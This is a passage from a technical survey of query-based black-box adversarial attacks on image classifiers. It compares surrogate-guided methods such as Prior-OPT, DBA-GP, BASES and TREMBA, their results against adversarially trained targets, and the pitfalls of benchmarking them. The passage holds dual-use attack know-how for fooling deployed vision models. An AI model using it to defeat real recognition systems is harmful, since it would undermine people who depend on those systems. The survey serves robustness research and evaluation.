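where the s values are the surrogate's class scores at x + λ₀θ/‖θ‖. If turning the ray lowers the correct class's lead at this distance, the surrogate's boundary has moved closer. The researchers prove that the gradient of h is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's distance.

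They propose two ways to use this gradient. Prior-Sign-OPT treats it as one more direction and measures only its sign. Prior-OPT measures its slope. The attacker makes the surrogate gradient p perpendicular to the random directions, combines the random directions into a single sign-based direction v⊥ of length 1, and uses binary searches to measure the slopes a and b along p and v⊥. The estimate is

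a·p + b·v⊥

As in the estimator of Cheng, Wu and Zhu, the measured slopes set the weights. If α is the surrogate's agreement with the target, the squared cosine of the Prior-OPT estimate averages

α² + (1 − α²)·[1 + (2/π)(q − 2)] / (D − 1)

For an Inception-size image and 200 directions, the formulas give these approximate cosines:

| α | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
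| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.102 |
| 0.30 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.301 |

Prior-Sign-OPT gains little because it gives the surrogate the same weight as each of the 199 random directions. Even a perfect surrogate would produce a cosine of only 1/√200, or 0.071. For CIFAR-size images, Ma, Xu and colleagues calculate that Prior-Sign-OPT with 200 directions beats Sign-OPT only when α is between about 0.014 and 0.611.

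According to the Prior-OPT paper's analysis, Prior-OPT with one surrogate beats Sign-OPT whenever α² exceeds about 2/(πD). At ImageNet size, α only has to exceed about 0.0015. This condition ignores the queries used by the two binary searches. If each search takes 20 queries, Sign-OPT could use those 40 queries to test 40 more random directions, which raises the threshold on α to about 0.01.

At α = 0.1, the random directions raise the cosine only from 0.100 to 0.102, but the attack still needs them. Ma, Xu and colleagues tried Prior-OPT without random directions in targeted attacks on GC ViT, a transformer, using a ResNet-50 surrogate. The mean ℓ2 perturbation stalled at about 53, while the full attack reduced it to 12.9 after 20,000 queries. Without random directions, the attack probably gets stuck once a step fails, as GFCS does without its fallback.

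### Perturbation sizes on ImageNet

The next table gives the mean ℓ2 perturbation in untargeted attacks on 1,000 images after 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 queries. The first and second surrogates are Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception for attacks on Inception-v4, and ResNet-50 and ConViT, a transformer, for attacks on ViT. SQBA is an earlier attack that combines a surrogate's gradient with estimates made at the boundary.

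| Attack | Inception-v4 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 86.7, 18.3, 8.8 | 51.1, 8.6, 4.6 |
| GeoDA, no surrogate | 29.2, 12.5, 9.7 | 18.9, 8.0, 6.3 |
| SQBA, one surrogate | 26.1, 11.2, 7.4 | 21.7, 7.7, 5.2 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, one surrogate | 82.0, 12.8, 5.8 | 50.2, 9.5, 4.9 |
| Prior-OPT, one surrogate | 49.3, 5.7, 4.0 | 42.8, 8.8, 5.2 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 42.5, 3.9, 3.1 | 26.5, 4.9, 3.6 |
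| Prior-OPT, one surrogate, PGD start | 22.9, 6.6, 4.5 | 29.1, 8.2, 5.0 |

On Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with one surrogate ends with a perturbation less than half the size of Sign-OPT's. It also beats the biased boundary search of Brunner and colleagues, which reached a perturbation of 14.2 with the same surrogate. However, Ma, Xu and colleagues ran that attack without its smooth noise and mask, the two changes that had helped it most.

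With only 1,000 queries, the starting direction matters more than the gradient estimate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about attacks limited to fewer than 100 queries, which have little chance to improve a poor start. On Inception-v4, starting from a PGD example made on the surrogate raised the share of images within an ℓ2 budget of 16.4 from 17.8% to 64.7% after 1,000 queries. By 10,000 queries, the ordinary start was slightly ahead, at 99.1% against 98.1%. Attacks without access to scores still need many more queries. LeBA, which uses scores, averaged 473 queries on the same target with the same ℓ2 budget, even with failures counted as 10,000, although it used different images and a different surrogate.

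### Several surrogates and other architectures

With several surrogates, Prior-OPT makes their gradients perpendicular to one another and measures the slope along each, so each surrogate adds another binary search per step. The table shows the mean ℓ2 perturbation after 10,000 queries for three transformer targets.

| Target | No surrogate (Sign-OPT) | ResNet-50 | ConViT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
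| ViT | 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| GC ViT | 7.2 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Swin | 9.9 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Adding ConViT helps mostly because it resembles the targets more closely, since ConViT alone does nearly as well as the pair on ViT and Swin. With the convolutional surrogate alone, the final perturbation on ViT was larger than Sign-OPT's. Adding three more transformer surrogates reduced the perturbation on Swin to 2.6. On ResNet-101, a single ResNet-50 surrogate reduced the perturbation from 4.8 to 2.2, and adding four more convolutional surrogates reduced it only to 1.6.

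Surrogates also helped against CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had found adversarial examples within an ℓ2 distance of 12.3 for 19.4% of images. Prior-OPT did so for 51.4% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 89.8% with five surrogates. The surrogates were trained only on ImageNet, so surrogates can help without sharing the target's training set.

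The advantage is less consistent in other tests. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT was ahead of Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries but behind it after 20,000, when its mean perturbation was 19.8 against Sign-OPT's 16.3. Prior-Sign-OPT reached 11.7. Ma, Xu and colleagues suggest that the binary searches waste queries when α is small. The surrogate's gradient may also be less relevant in targeted attacks, because the ray may not reach the chosen class on the surrogate, in which case the attack uses the surrogate's boundary with some other class. *GuidedRay* (2026) focuses on targeted attacks and uses diversity to guide the choice of directions.

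In ℓ∞ attacks on ViT, Prior-OPT with two surrogates had a smaller mean perturbation than Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries, but a larger one after 10,000 (0.106 versus 0.064).

On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-110 as the surrogate, SQBA and Prior-Sign-OPT produced the best results, and the researchers leave improving their method on this dataset to future work. The smaller image size may explain why Prior-OPT did not perform best here. In 3,072 dimensions, Sign-OPT reaches a cosine of 0.20 with 200 random directions, and Prior-OPT with an α of 0.1 raises it only to 0.23. At ImageNet size, the same α makes the estimate almost five times as accurate.

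### Time and image priors without a surrogate

*Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the two priors from the bandit attack to the hard-label setting. Its attack, DBA-GP, uses the returned labels to estimate a gradient at the decision boundary, moves along that gradient, and uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original image.

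The bandit attack reuses its last gradient estimate because the image moves only slightly between steps, but a hard-label attack starts far from the original and makes large moves at first. On 50 ImageNet images, Liu, Huang and colleagues found that successive gradients were not very similar during the first 50 steps and became more similar later. Even then, reusing an estimate achieves little, because each step already goes as far as it usefully can along its direction. In a test on MNIST, simply adding past estimates to the current one made the attack worse.

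DBA-GP subtracts them instead. It looks at the last five steps and selects those whose images are close to the current one and whose gradient estimates have a cosine above 0.1 with the current estimate. If c is the current estimate and p the sum of the selected ones, both scaled to length 1, the attacker moves along

2c − p

If c and p have a cosine of 0.5, this removes the old direction entirely.

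Past steps can still be useful as momentum in the ray search. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, keep a running direction m alongside θ, estimate the gradient at a point between the two, and use it to update both. They report that this method and a version that adds surrogate gradients outperform 13 earlier attacks. So whether an attacker should follow or avoid past directions depends on how the search uses them.

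DBA-GP also changes the image prior. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that neighbouring pixels are less likely to have gradients of the same sign when their colours differ sharply, as they do at the edge of an object. So they smooth each random direction with a joint bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with nearby pixels of similar colour and leaves edges sharp.

In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, with 50 pairs of ImageNet images and a limit of 5,000 queries, DBA-GP brought 48% of images within an ℓ2 distance of 12.3, compared with 2% for Sign-OPT and 36% for QEBA, an earlier attack that searches smaller subspaces. On VGG-16, DBA-GP and QEBA tied at 36%. With the same query limit and distance, Prior-OPT with two surrogates succeeded on 24.7% of images against GC ViT, and Sign-OPT on 8.5%. DBA-GP and Prior-OPT can't be ranked from these figures because the targets and images differ.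 But the figures agree with the tests by Brunner and colleagues, in which image structure helped a targeted attack more than a surrogate did. Prior-OPT draws its random directions from the full pixel space, so it could also use smoothing.

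## Adversarially trained and dissimilar targets

Most targets in the earlier tests were ordinary classifiers, and many came from the same families as the surrogates. For *RobustBlack*, Djilani and colleagues ran 13 attacks on two ResNet-50s, one trained normally and one trained adversarially, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Nine of the attacks only transfer examples from a surrogate. Square Attack and the hard-label attack SignFlip send queries but use no surrogate, while BASES and TREMBA combine queries with a surrogate.

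With ordinary surrogates, BASES succeeded on 81.1% of images against the ordinary network and 2.8% against the adversarially trained one. TREMBA's success rate fell from 89.6% to 3.6%. Square Attack did best against the adversarially trained network, succeeding on 16.1% of images within 1,000 queries. Four times as many search steps raised TREMBA's rate only to 5.2%, and BASES succeeded on 2.6% with four times as many PGD steps per query. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, TREMBA reached 32.7% and BASES 13.8% against the adversarially trained network, while both exceeded 99% against the ordinary one.

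### Misleading gradients and missing adversarial examples

A low success rate can have two causes. The surrogate's gradient may point in a poor direction for the target, or the image may have no adversarial example within the budget. A linear approximation shows how the two are related. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin m, so the attacker has to raise the margin loss by m. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε whose direction has cosine c with the target's gradient raises the loss by about εc‖∇f‖. It therefore succeeds if

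c ≥ m / (ε‖∇f‖)

The right-hand side is how accurate the attack's direction must be, measured as a cosine. An ordinary network's loss is steep, so the required cosine is small and a rough direction is enough. Adversarial training flattens the loss, which raises the required cosine. If the required cosine is above 1, no direction works, because a cosine can't be larger than 1.

A white-box attack on the same target helps show why a black-box attack failed. It follows the target's own gradient, so its direction is about as accurate as possible. If it fools the target on an image, an adversarial example exists there, and a black-box attack's failure on that image must come from its search. A white-box failure is weaker evidence that no adversarial example exists, because the network's gradient may be masked, as it is in some networks after single-step adversarial training. A black-box attack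 that succeeds more often than the white-box one is a warning sign of such masking.

AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 43.8% of images. If TREMBA had succeeded on 90% of those images, matching its rate on the ordinary network, it would have succeeded on about 39% of all images. By this rough count, a shortage of adversarial examples explains the fall from 90% to 39%, and the further fall to 3.6% must come from the search failing to find examples that exist.

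That calculation somewhat overstates how much of the failure is due to the surrogates, because an image may need a cosine of 0.8, which a white-box attack can reach but almost no black-box attack can. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, is a useful control. It succeeded about 37% as often as AutoAttack, compared with 8% for TREMBA and 6% for BASES. A black-box search can therefore succeed on many of the vulnerable images, and the ordinary surrogates made the attacks miss them.

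Another defended model in the study separates the causes more clearly. It mixes an adversarially trained Swin-L with an ordinary ConvNeXt. AutoAttack succeeded about equally often against the mixture (25.5%) and against an adversarially trained Swin-L alone (26.0%). But BASES with ordinary surrogates succeeded on 4.8% of images against the mixture and only 1.3% against the Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary half of the mixture lets through adversarial examples from ordinary surrogates.

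### How attacks respond to a useless gradient

An attack that measures the surrogate's agreement with the target wastes few queries when α is close to zero. P-RGF sets λ* to 0 and searches at random, so it wastes only the queries it used for the measurement, about two for every 50 random directions. Fixing λ at 0.5 does more harm. If the surrogate's gradient is perpendicular to the target's, half of each direction's squared length lies along the surrogate's gradient and adds nothing to the estimate, whose similarity to the target's gradient falls by about 29%.

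A poor surrogate does more harm to attacks that step along its gradients, because useless steps use up the perturbation budget. Suppose an attacker takes T perpendicular steps of equal length, each with cosine α to the target's gradient after choosing the better sign. The combined perturbation then has cosine α√T to that gradient. GFCS takes steps of length 2, so about 67 perpendicular steps fill an ℓ2 budget of 16.4. Using the whole budget this way gives a cosine of 0.82 if α = 0.1, but only 0.016 if α = 0.0019, the typical value for a random direction.

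GFCS, BASES and TREMBA can't easily recover when their surrogates differ too much from the target, because they search only among perturbations derived from those surrogates. CG-Attack transfers only part of what it learns from its surrogates, so its search is less constrained by them.

### Why adversarial training changes the gradient

An ordinary network can classify images using faint patterns that correlate with the labels but that a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training penalises this, so the network has to rely more on patterns that survive the perturbation. This changes its gradient, even if its architecture and training images stay the same.

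In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of four ordinary and four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They replaced each gradient value with its sign (+1 or −1), or with 0 if it was very small, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting maps. The maps of adversarially trained networks concentrated on the objects in the picture and were consistently similar to one another. The maps of ordinary networks were noisy, and their similarity was near zero both to one another and to those of adversarially trained networks. Djilani and colleagues compared full gradients on 1,000 images and also found that the gradients of adversarially trained targets matched those of adversarially trained surrogates better than those of ordinary ones.

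Transfer rates follow the same pattern. Wang and colleagues used 500 images that every network classified correctly and a perturbation budget of 4/255. PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on two images (0.4%), while PGD with the target's own gradient succeeded on 32.2%. Examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%, although a white-box attack on the ordinary network always succeeded. Both networks have the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the low transfer rates.

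Coarse patterns also appear to transfer better than fine detail to adversarially trained targets. Two of the transfer attacks in *RobustBlack* resize the image at random before computing the surrogate's gradient, and one of them also blurs the gradient, which removes fine detail. With a budget of 16/255, blurring lowered the success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 from 94.6% to 83.5% but raised it on the adversarially trained one from 12.1% to 15.6%. The changes went in the same directions at 4/255, though the rate on the adversarially trained network rose only from 1.9% to 2.3%. These results agree with those of Sharma, Ding and Brubaker and of AdvFlow on defended models.

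### Attacking with robust surrogates

If adversarial training makes gradients more alike, an attacker who uses adversarially trained surrogates should recover some of the lost agreement. Djilani and colleagues tested this with a robust WideResNet-101-2 and, for BASES and TREMBA, also a robust Swin-B. The table gives success rates at 4/255. All the targets except the first are defended, and the last is the mixture of an ordinary and a robust network.

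| Target | AutoAttack | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, robust surrogates | TREMBA, ordinary surrogates | TREMBA, robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | – | 81.1% | 17.9% | 89.6% | 67.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 2.4% | 12.0% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 1.2% | 12.0% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 1.3% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 25.5% | 4.8% | 11.8% | 2.9% | 5.3% |

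Against the Swin-L, robust surrogates raised BASES's success rate tenfold, to 12.6%. This is higher than Square Attack's 8.7% and nearly half of AutoAttack's rate. AutoAttack also fails on most of the images on which BASES still fails, so the remaining shortfall of BASES is much smaller than its 12.6% success rate suggests.

Against the ResNet-18, BASES with robust surrogates reached only a quarter of AutoAttack's rate, and Square Attack did better than BASES, with 20.6%. The reason is probably the training method. The same developers trained the surrogate Swin-B and the Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L targets, all with heavy data augmentation and pretraining, whereas the ResNet-18 had plain adversarial training. BASES did about equally well on the Swin-L and the ConvNeXt-L, so sharing a training method seems to have mattered more than sharing an architecture. This explanation remains uncertain because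 the ResNet-18 is also a much smaller network.

Robust surrogates were a poor choice against the ordinary ResNet-50. BASES lost 63 percentage points, although part of that loss may come from using far fewer robust surrogates than the ten ordinary ones. *RobustBlack* therefore recommends matching the surrogate's robustness to the target's. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust could put both kinds of surrogate into one BASES ensemble and use the target's scores to adjust the weights.

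The transfer attack LGV provides an accidental test of whether robustness itself is responsible. Before attacking, LGV trains its surrogate for a few more epochs at a high learning rate and saves copies of the weights during those epochs. This training destroyed the surrogate's robustness, and the copies classified none of AutoAttack's adversarial examples correctly. Starting from the robust WideResNet raised LGV's success rate on the Swin-L only from 1.1% to 1.6%. The Ghost Networks attack perturbs the same surrogate without retraining it. The perturbed surrogate kept about 52% robust accuracy, and the attack's success rate rose from 0.5% to 8.2%.

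*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's rank and how well its adversarial examples transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack. Whether the surrogate has a defence may matter more than how strong that defence is.

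The advice to use ordinary surrogates against ordinary targets also depends on the perturbation budget. In Wang and colleagues' tests at 16/255, PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled ordinary networks on an average of 78.5% of images, while PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 6.2% on its targets. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used the same budget and also found that adversarially trained surrogates produced more damaging examples for both kinds of target. With a budget this large, the coarse patterns from a robust surrogate can damage features that nearly every classifier uses. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this success to general distortion of the image rather than shared gradients, and they recommend testing transfer at 4/255.

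### Robust surrogates with many queries

Huang and Zhang had already tested matching surrogates in 2019, with far more queries. For CIFAR-10, their surrogate was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and the target was a ResNeXt that Huang and Zhang trained in the same way. For ImageNet, both networks combined multi-step adversarial training with layers that remove noise from internal features. The untargeted attacks had a perturbation limit of 0.031 and a query limit of 50,000. As before, the mean query counts include a penalty for attacks that fail more often than the best one.

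| Attack | CIFAR-10 ResNeXt | ImageNet ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 32.2%, 24,521 | 29.7%, 26,526 |
| AutoZOOM | 33.7%, 14,870 | 38.8%, 14,605 |
| P-RGF | 22.4%, 25,818 | 32.5%, 17,926 |
| P-RGF, transferred start | 20.9%, 27,222 | 31.0%, 19,262 |
| TREMBA | 42.7%, 2,528 | 49.6%, 5,985 |

TREMBA's 42.7% success rate on CIFAR-10 may be close to the limit, though it is far below its near-perfect results on ordinary targets. According to figures from Mądry and colleagues, PGD with the surrogate network's own gradient and the same budget fooled that network on about 48% of the images it had classified correctly. If the ResNeXt is about as robust, TREMBA succeeded about 90% as often as a white-box attack would have. The corresponding ratio in *RobustBlack*, with ordinary surrogates, was 8%. The perturbation budget and query limit were also smaller there, so the surrogates don't explain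 the whole difference.

P-RGF did worse on CIFAR-10 than NES, even though it had the same robust surrogate and NES had none. A possible reason is that P-RGF follows only the surrogate's gradient when the two models' gradients are similar enough. The errors in a surrogate's gradient tend to repeat from step to step, whereas random errors partly cancel. P-RGF could therefore reach the image that is worst for the surrogate and stay there, while NES keeps trying new directions.

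Robust surrogates can also give poor starting points. Huang and Zhang note that a generator has limited ability to fool a defended network, so the encoder's output may not be the best starting point. They tried adjusting the embedding first by gradient descent on the surrogate, which takes no queries. On ImageNet, this raised TREMBA's success rate slightly, to 50.4%, and lowered the mean query count to 4,771, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered the success rate to 41.6% and nearly doubled the mean query count.

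AutoZOOM did worse than NES on ordinary ImageNet classifiers but beat it on both defended targets. Huang and Zhang suspect that its low-frequency perturbations work better against defended networks. In the hard-label setting, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* reports that Prior-OPT did best against defended networks when it had two adversarially trained surrogates.

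### Differences in architecture

An ordinary target can also resist attacks made on a surrogate if the two networks are different enough. Wang and colleagues found that, at 4/255, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ConvNeXt-B on 3.4% of images, a Swin-B on 3.6% and a ViT-B on 1.4%. White-box attacks usually fool undefended networks like these on nearly every image, so the failure comes almost entirely from the surrogate. The best of seven transfer attacks raised the rates to 21.8%, 13.0% and 8.2%, so the ResNet-50 contains more useful information about these targets than plain PGD extracts.

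These figures are for finished adversarial examples. A surrogate whose examples fail to transfer may still provide a useful direction, but hard-label tests of Prior-OPT on transformers suggest that this also depends on architecture.

Differences in architecture seem to hinder transfer less among adversarially trained networks. Wang and colleagues made PGD examples on each of four such networks and tested them on the other three. The last column gives the transfer rate divided by the white-box rate on the same target, to adjust for how hard that target is to attack in general.

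| Adversarially trained target | White-box success | Transfer from the other three | Share of white-box rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 6.8–7.4% | 21–23% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 1.4–2.2% | 10–15% |
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 7.4–13.6% | 18–32% |
| Swin-B | 32.4% | 3.6–5.4% | 11–17% |

The raw rates are low, but as a share of the white-box rate they are 8 to 27 times the 1.2% that the ordinary ResNet-50 achieved against its robust counterpart. The highest share, 32%, was for transfer from the Swin-B to the ViT-B, two models from the same developers. This again suggests that the training method affects transfer. But most of the examples that a white-box attack could find did not transfer, so an attacker would still need queries.

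Transfer was stronger when the robust networks also shared an architecture. Wang and colleagues tested systems that answer questions about pictures and differed only in their image encoder. Examples made with one adversarially trained ViT-L/14 encoder achieved 43% to 91% of the white-box rate on another. Examples made with the ordinary CLIP encoder, which has the same architecture, almost never worked on the robust ones.

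A slightly robust surrogate may help an attack transfer to a different architecture, even when the target is not adversarially trained. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) used a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a very small ℓ2 budget of 0.01, and describes them as significantly better surrogates than ordinary ones. A standard targeted attack made a Swin target predict the chosen class for 13.1% of images with the ResNet-18 and 23.2% with the ResNet-50. The paper's own attack raised these rates to 25.7% and 41.6%.

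*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) explains such results by a trade-off between how closely the surrogate's gradient agrees with the target's and how smooth the surrogate is, meaning how little its gradient varies as the image changes. A smooth surrogate gives a direction that remains useful over a longer step. Mild adversarial training can improve smoothness without losing too much agreement with ordinary targets, while strong adversarial training may lose more from reduced agreement than it gains from smoothness. The best balance depends on the perturbation budget.

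### Differences in data, labels and input size

Different training data also weaken the prior, though usually less abruptly, as the Subspace Attack tests showed. Data from a different distribution may do more harm. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* finds that when the attacker doesn't know the target's training data, a surrogate trained on the original data is still a better choice on average than one trained on an altered version.

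When a surrogate and target have different labels, they have usually been trained on different images too, so the two effects are hard to separate. The MCG generator, for example, saved far fewer queries when the surrogate and target had different ImageNet classes, but their training images also differed. EigenBA and ODS don't need a score for the correct class from the surrogate, so they can still be used when the labels differ.

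The effect of input size is unclear. The resizing step in GFCS gives a gradient of the right size but may remove fine detail. The tests of Prior-OPT used surrogates with the same input size as the target, so they don't measure this effect. Isolating it would require two versions of the same surrogate that differ only in input resolution.

### Earlier results on defended models

These distinctions affect how to interpret some earlier claims of success against defences. Yang and colleagues report that LeBA kept success rates close to 100% on ImageNet, including against defended models, and Lord and colleagues found that GFCS also worked on an adversarially trained network. But in both papers the adversarially trained network was an Inception-v3 trained on single-step adversarial examples, and such networks generally remain vulnerable to attacks that take several steps.

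A single-step-trained network may even be a good target for a surrogate-based attack. If the training has made the network's own gradient uninformative, attacks that estimate this gradient become harder, but a surrogate trained in the ordinary way can still supply a useful direction. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) also supports grouping these networks with ordinary ones, since it found that surrogates from the middle of training produced more transferable examples for ordinary and weak single-step-trained models, but not for robust ones. The robust models in that test were trained with the improved single-step method of Wong and Rice, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine whether adversarial training works.

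TREMBA's tests are more informative because Huang and Zhang chose targets with multi-step adversarial training. But they gave every surrogate-based attack a similarly defended surrogate, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who has only ordinary networks. *RobustBlack* covers that case.

P-RGF's original tests on defended models used JPEG compression, random changes to the image and a denoising network. These defences process the image to weaken the perturbation, but an attacker who prepares for them can still find many adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues placed JPEG compression in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, PGD examples made on the ResNet-50 alone succeeded on 19.4% of images. Examples made by running PGD through a small denoising diffusion model followed by the same network succeeded on 82.2%. The attacker had the target's exact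 classifier, which made transfer easier than in a real attack. Still, AutoAttack with full access to the adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded on only 43.8% at the same limit, so success against JPEG compression is a poor guide to success against adversarial training.

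## Comparing the attacks fairly

Most of the query counts above come from papers that introduce a new attack. Their authors choose the targets, images, settings and competing attacks, and the competitors often start with less knowledge of the target. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker knows and can do. They used four dimensions:

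- whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final image
- whether the target returns only its top label, the scores of the k leading classes, or every score
- how far the attacker's own data overlap with the target's training data
- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model

A downloaded surrogate complicates the third dimension. The attacker may have no data but still benefits if the surrogate and the target share training images. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such attacks by the surrogate's training data.

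### Giving the baseline a surrogate

Tashiro and colleagues reported that ODS-RGF, which estimates gradients along directions from four surrogates, beat Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. Suya and colleagues repeated the comparison but let Square Attack use the same four surrogates in the simplest way. The attacker first tries adversarial examples made on the surrogates against the target, then runs Square Attack only on the images where these fail.

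| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | Four | 100% | 117 |

When both attacks had the same knowledge, the supposedly weaker one needed less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's queries. Most of this saving must come from the transfer step. If the images that still needed a search took Square Attack's usual 2,317 queries, they would make up only about 5% of the total. The test therefore shows that ODS-RGF used queries on images where a single transferred example would have succeeded, but it provides little evidence about which search is better.

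Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *TransferBench*, applied a similar control to attacks that use several surrogates and a few queries, including Subspace Attack, GFCS and BASES, whose original tests used 3 to 20 surrogates. In the control, the attacker weights all the surrogates equally and queries the target only to check whether the image has succeeded. Brau and colleagues found that this did better than using the target's answers to refine the attack, and that success depended mostly on how closely the surrogates resembled the target. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, *TransferBench* reports little or no benefit from refinement.

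This fits the original results for BASES, which often succeeded before it had adjusted more than one weight. But it conflicts with the follow-up tests on segmentation models, where 20 queries nearly tripled the share of misclassified pixels. Changing the predicted class of every pixel in a region is harder than changing one label, so a first attempt may leave more for the search to improve. The *TransferBench* result doesn't extend to long searches such as Square Attack, which can succeed on images where no surrogate's adversarial example fools the target model.

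### Common settings in BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues removed many of the differences between papers by running the attacks in one code base, BlackboxBench, on the same images and with the same limits. BlackboxBench now includes 16 score-based attacks, five of which use surrogates. On ImageNet, the perturbation budget was 0.03 under the ℓ∞ norm or 3 under ℓ2, with a limit of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. They used the settings recommended in an attack's original paper if there were any, and otherwise searched for reasonable values.

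On a ResNet-50, MCG did best overall in both untargeted and targeted attacks, and P-RGF came close despite being several years older. BASES and CG-Attack also reached high success rates with few queries. Among the attacks without a surrogate, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter was the best gradient-estimation method.

The perturbation budget affects how much these attacks differ. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other score-based attack succeeded on all of them, so the success rate barely distinguished the attacks. At 1/255, the highest rate was 31%. Zheng and colleagues write that the leading surrogate-based attacks do better than the others at every budget, but they report the same figures for MCG and Square Attack at 1/255.

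BlackboxBench tests attacks under the same settings, but it doesn't give every attacker the same knowledge. It runs Square Attack without a surrogate, so we can't tell from its ranking whether MCG would beat Square Attack if the latter started from a perturbation transferred from a surrogate. It also averages queries over successful attacks only, which can change a ranking by itself.

### Counting the failures

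Suppose two attacks run on the same 100 images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on 80 images, using 200 queries on each, and fails on the other 20. Attack B uses 300 queries on each of those 80 images and 2,000 on each of 18 harder ones, and fails on the last two.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 98% |
| Median over successes | 200 | 300 |
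| Mean over successes | 200 | 612 |
| Mean over successes, divided by success rate | 250 | 625 |
| Huang and Zhang's adjusted mean | 2,000 | 612 |
| Mean with each failure counted as 10,000 | 2,160 | 800 |

Attack A has the lower median and mean over successes, but it fails on all the hard images. Dividing by the success rate, as Zheng and colleagues do when comparing how hard different targets are to attack, barely corrects for these failures.

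Huang and Zhang charge each attack for the images it missed relative to the most successful attack in the comparison. If attack i has success rate sᵢ and averages qᵢ queries over its successes, its adjusted mean is

qᵢ* = [(s_max − sᵢ)·Q + sᵢqᵢ] / s_max

where Q is the query limit and s_max is the highest success rate of any attack tested. For attack A this gives (0.18 × 10,000 + 0.80 × 200)/0.98 = 2,000. A drawback is that the result depends on which other attacks are in the table. If a third attack succeeded on all 100 images, A's adjusted mean would rise to 2,160 and B's to 800, although neither attack had changed.

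Counting every failure as the full limit avoids this problem. The resulting average is also the number of queries per image used by an attacker who stops at the limit. But the comparison still depends on the limit. If it were 1,000 instead of 10,000, attack B would fail on its 18 harder images too, and A would be at least as good on every measure in the table.

Plotting success rate against queries avoids most of these choices. Huang and Zhang do this because a few images that take thousands of queries can dominate a mean. In the example, A's curve would rise first and level off at 80%, and B's would overtake it after 2,000 queries.

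The same reversal occurs in their tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They allowed an ℓ∞ change of up to 0.2 and up to 50,000 queries. The surrogate had the same architecture as the first target but different weights. Each cell gives the success rate and the adjusted mean.

| Attack | ConvNet1 | ConvNet2 | FCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 97.9%, 4,380 | 90.3%, 5,428 | 100.0%, 1,183 |
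| NES, transferred start | 98.7%, 2,113 | 90.2%, 4,691 | 100.0%, 818 |
| P-RGF | 68.5%, 16,135 | 39.9%, 29,692 | 90.4%, 8,289 |
| TREMBA | 98.0%, 1,064 | 92.6%, 1,359 | 99.8%, 470 |

P-RGF did much worse than NES on all three targets, even though it had a surrogate. But solving the formula for qᵢ shows that on ConvNet1, P-RGF averaged only about 1,250 queries over its successful attacks, compared with about 4,020 for NES. A paper that reported only this average would have made P-RGF look three times faster.

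### Images, settings and re-runs

The choice of images also changes the query counts. Against Inception-v3, SimBA++ averaged 295.7 queries on the first set of 1,000 images that Yang and colleagues used and 183.0 on the second. The mean was 38% lower on the second set even though the attack, surrogate and target were the same. On the first set, retraining the surrogate lowered the mean by half that percentage.

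Zheng and colleagues found much smaller differences when they drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, with one image from each class. The attacks ranked in the same order on every set, and each attack's average changed little, even though individual images varied widely and some resisted nearly every attack. The two sets for SimBA++ may therefore have differed by more than chance, for example in how the researchers selected them. Comparing attacks on one set of images is much safer than comparing numbers from different papers.

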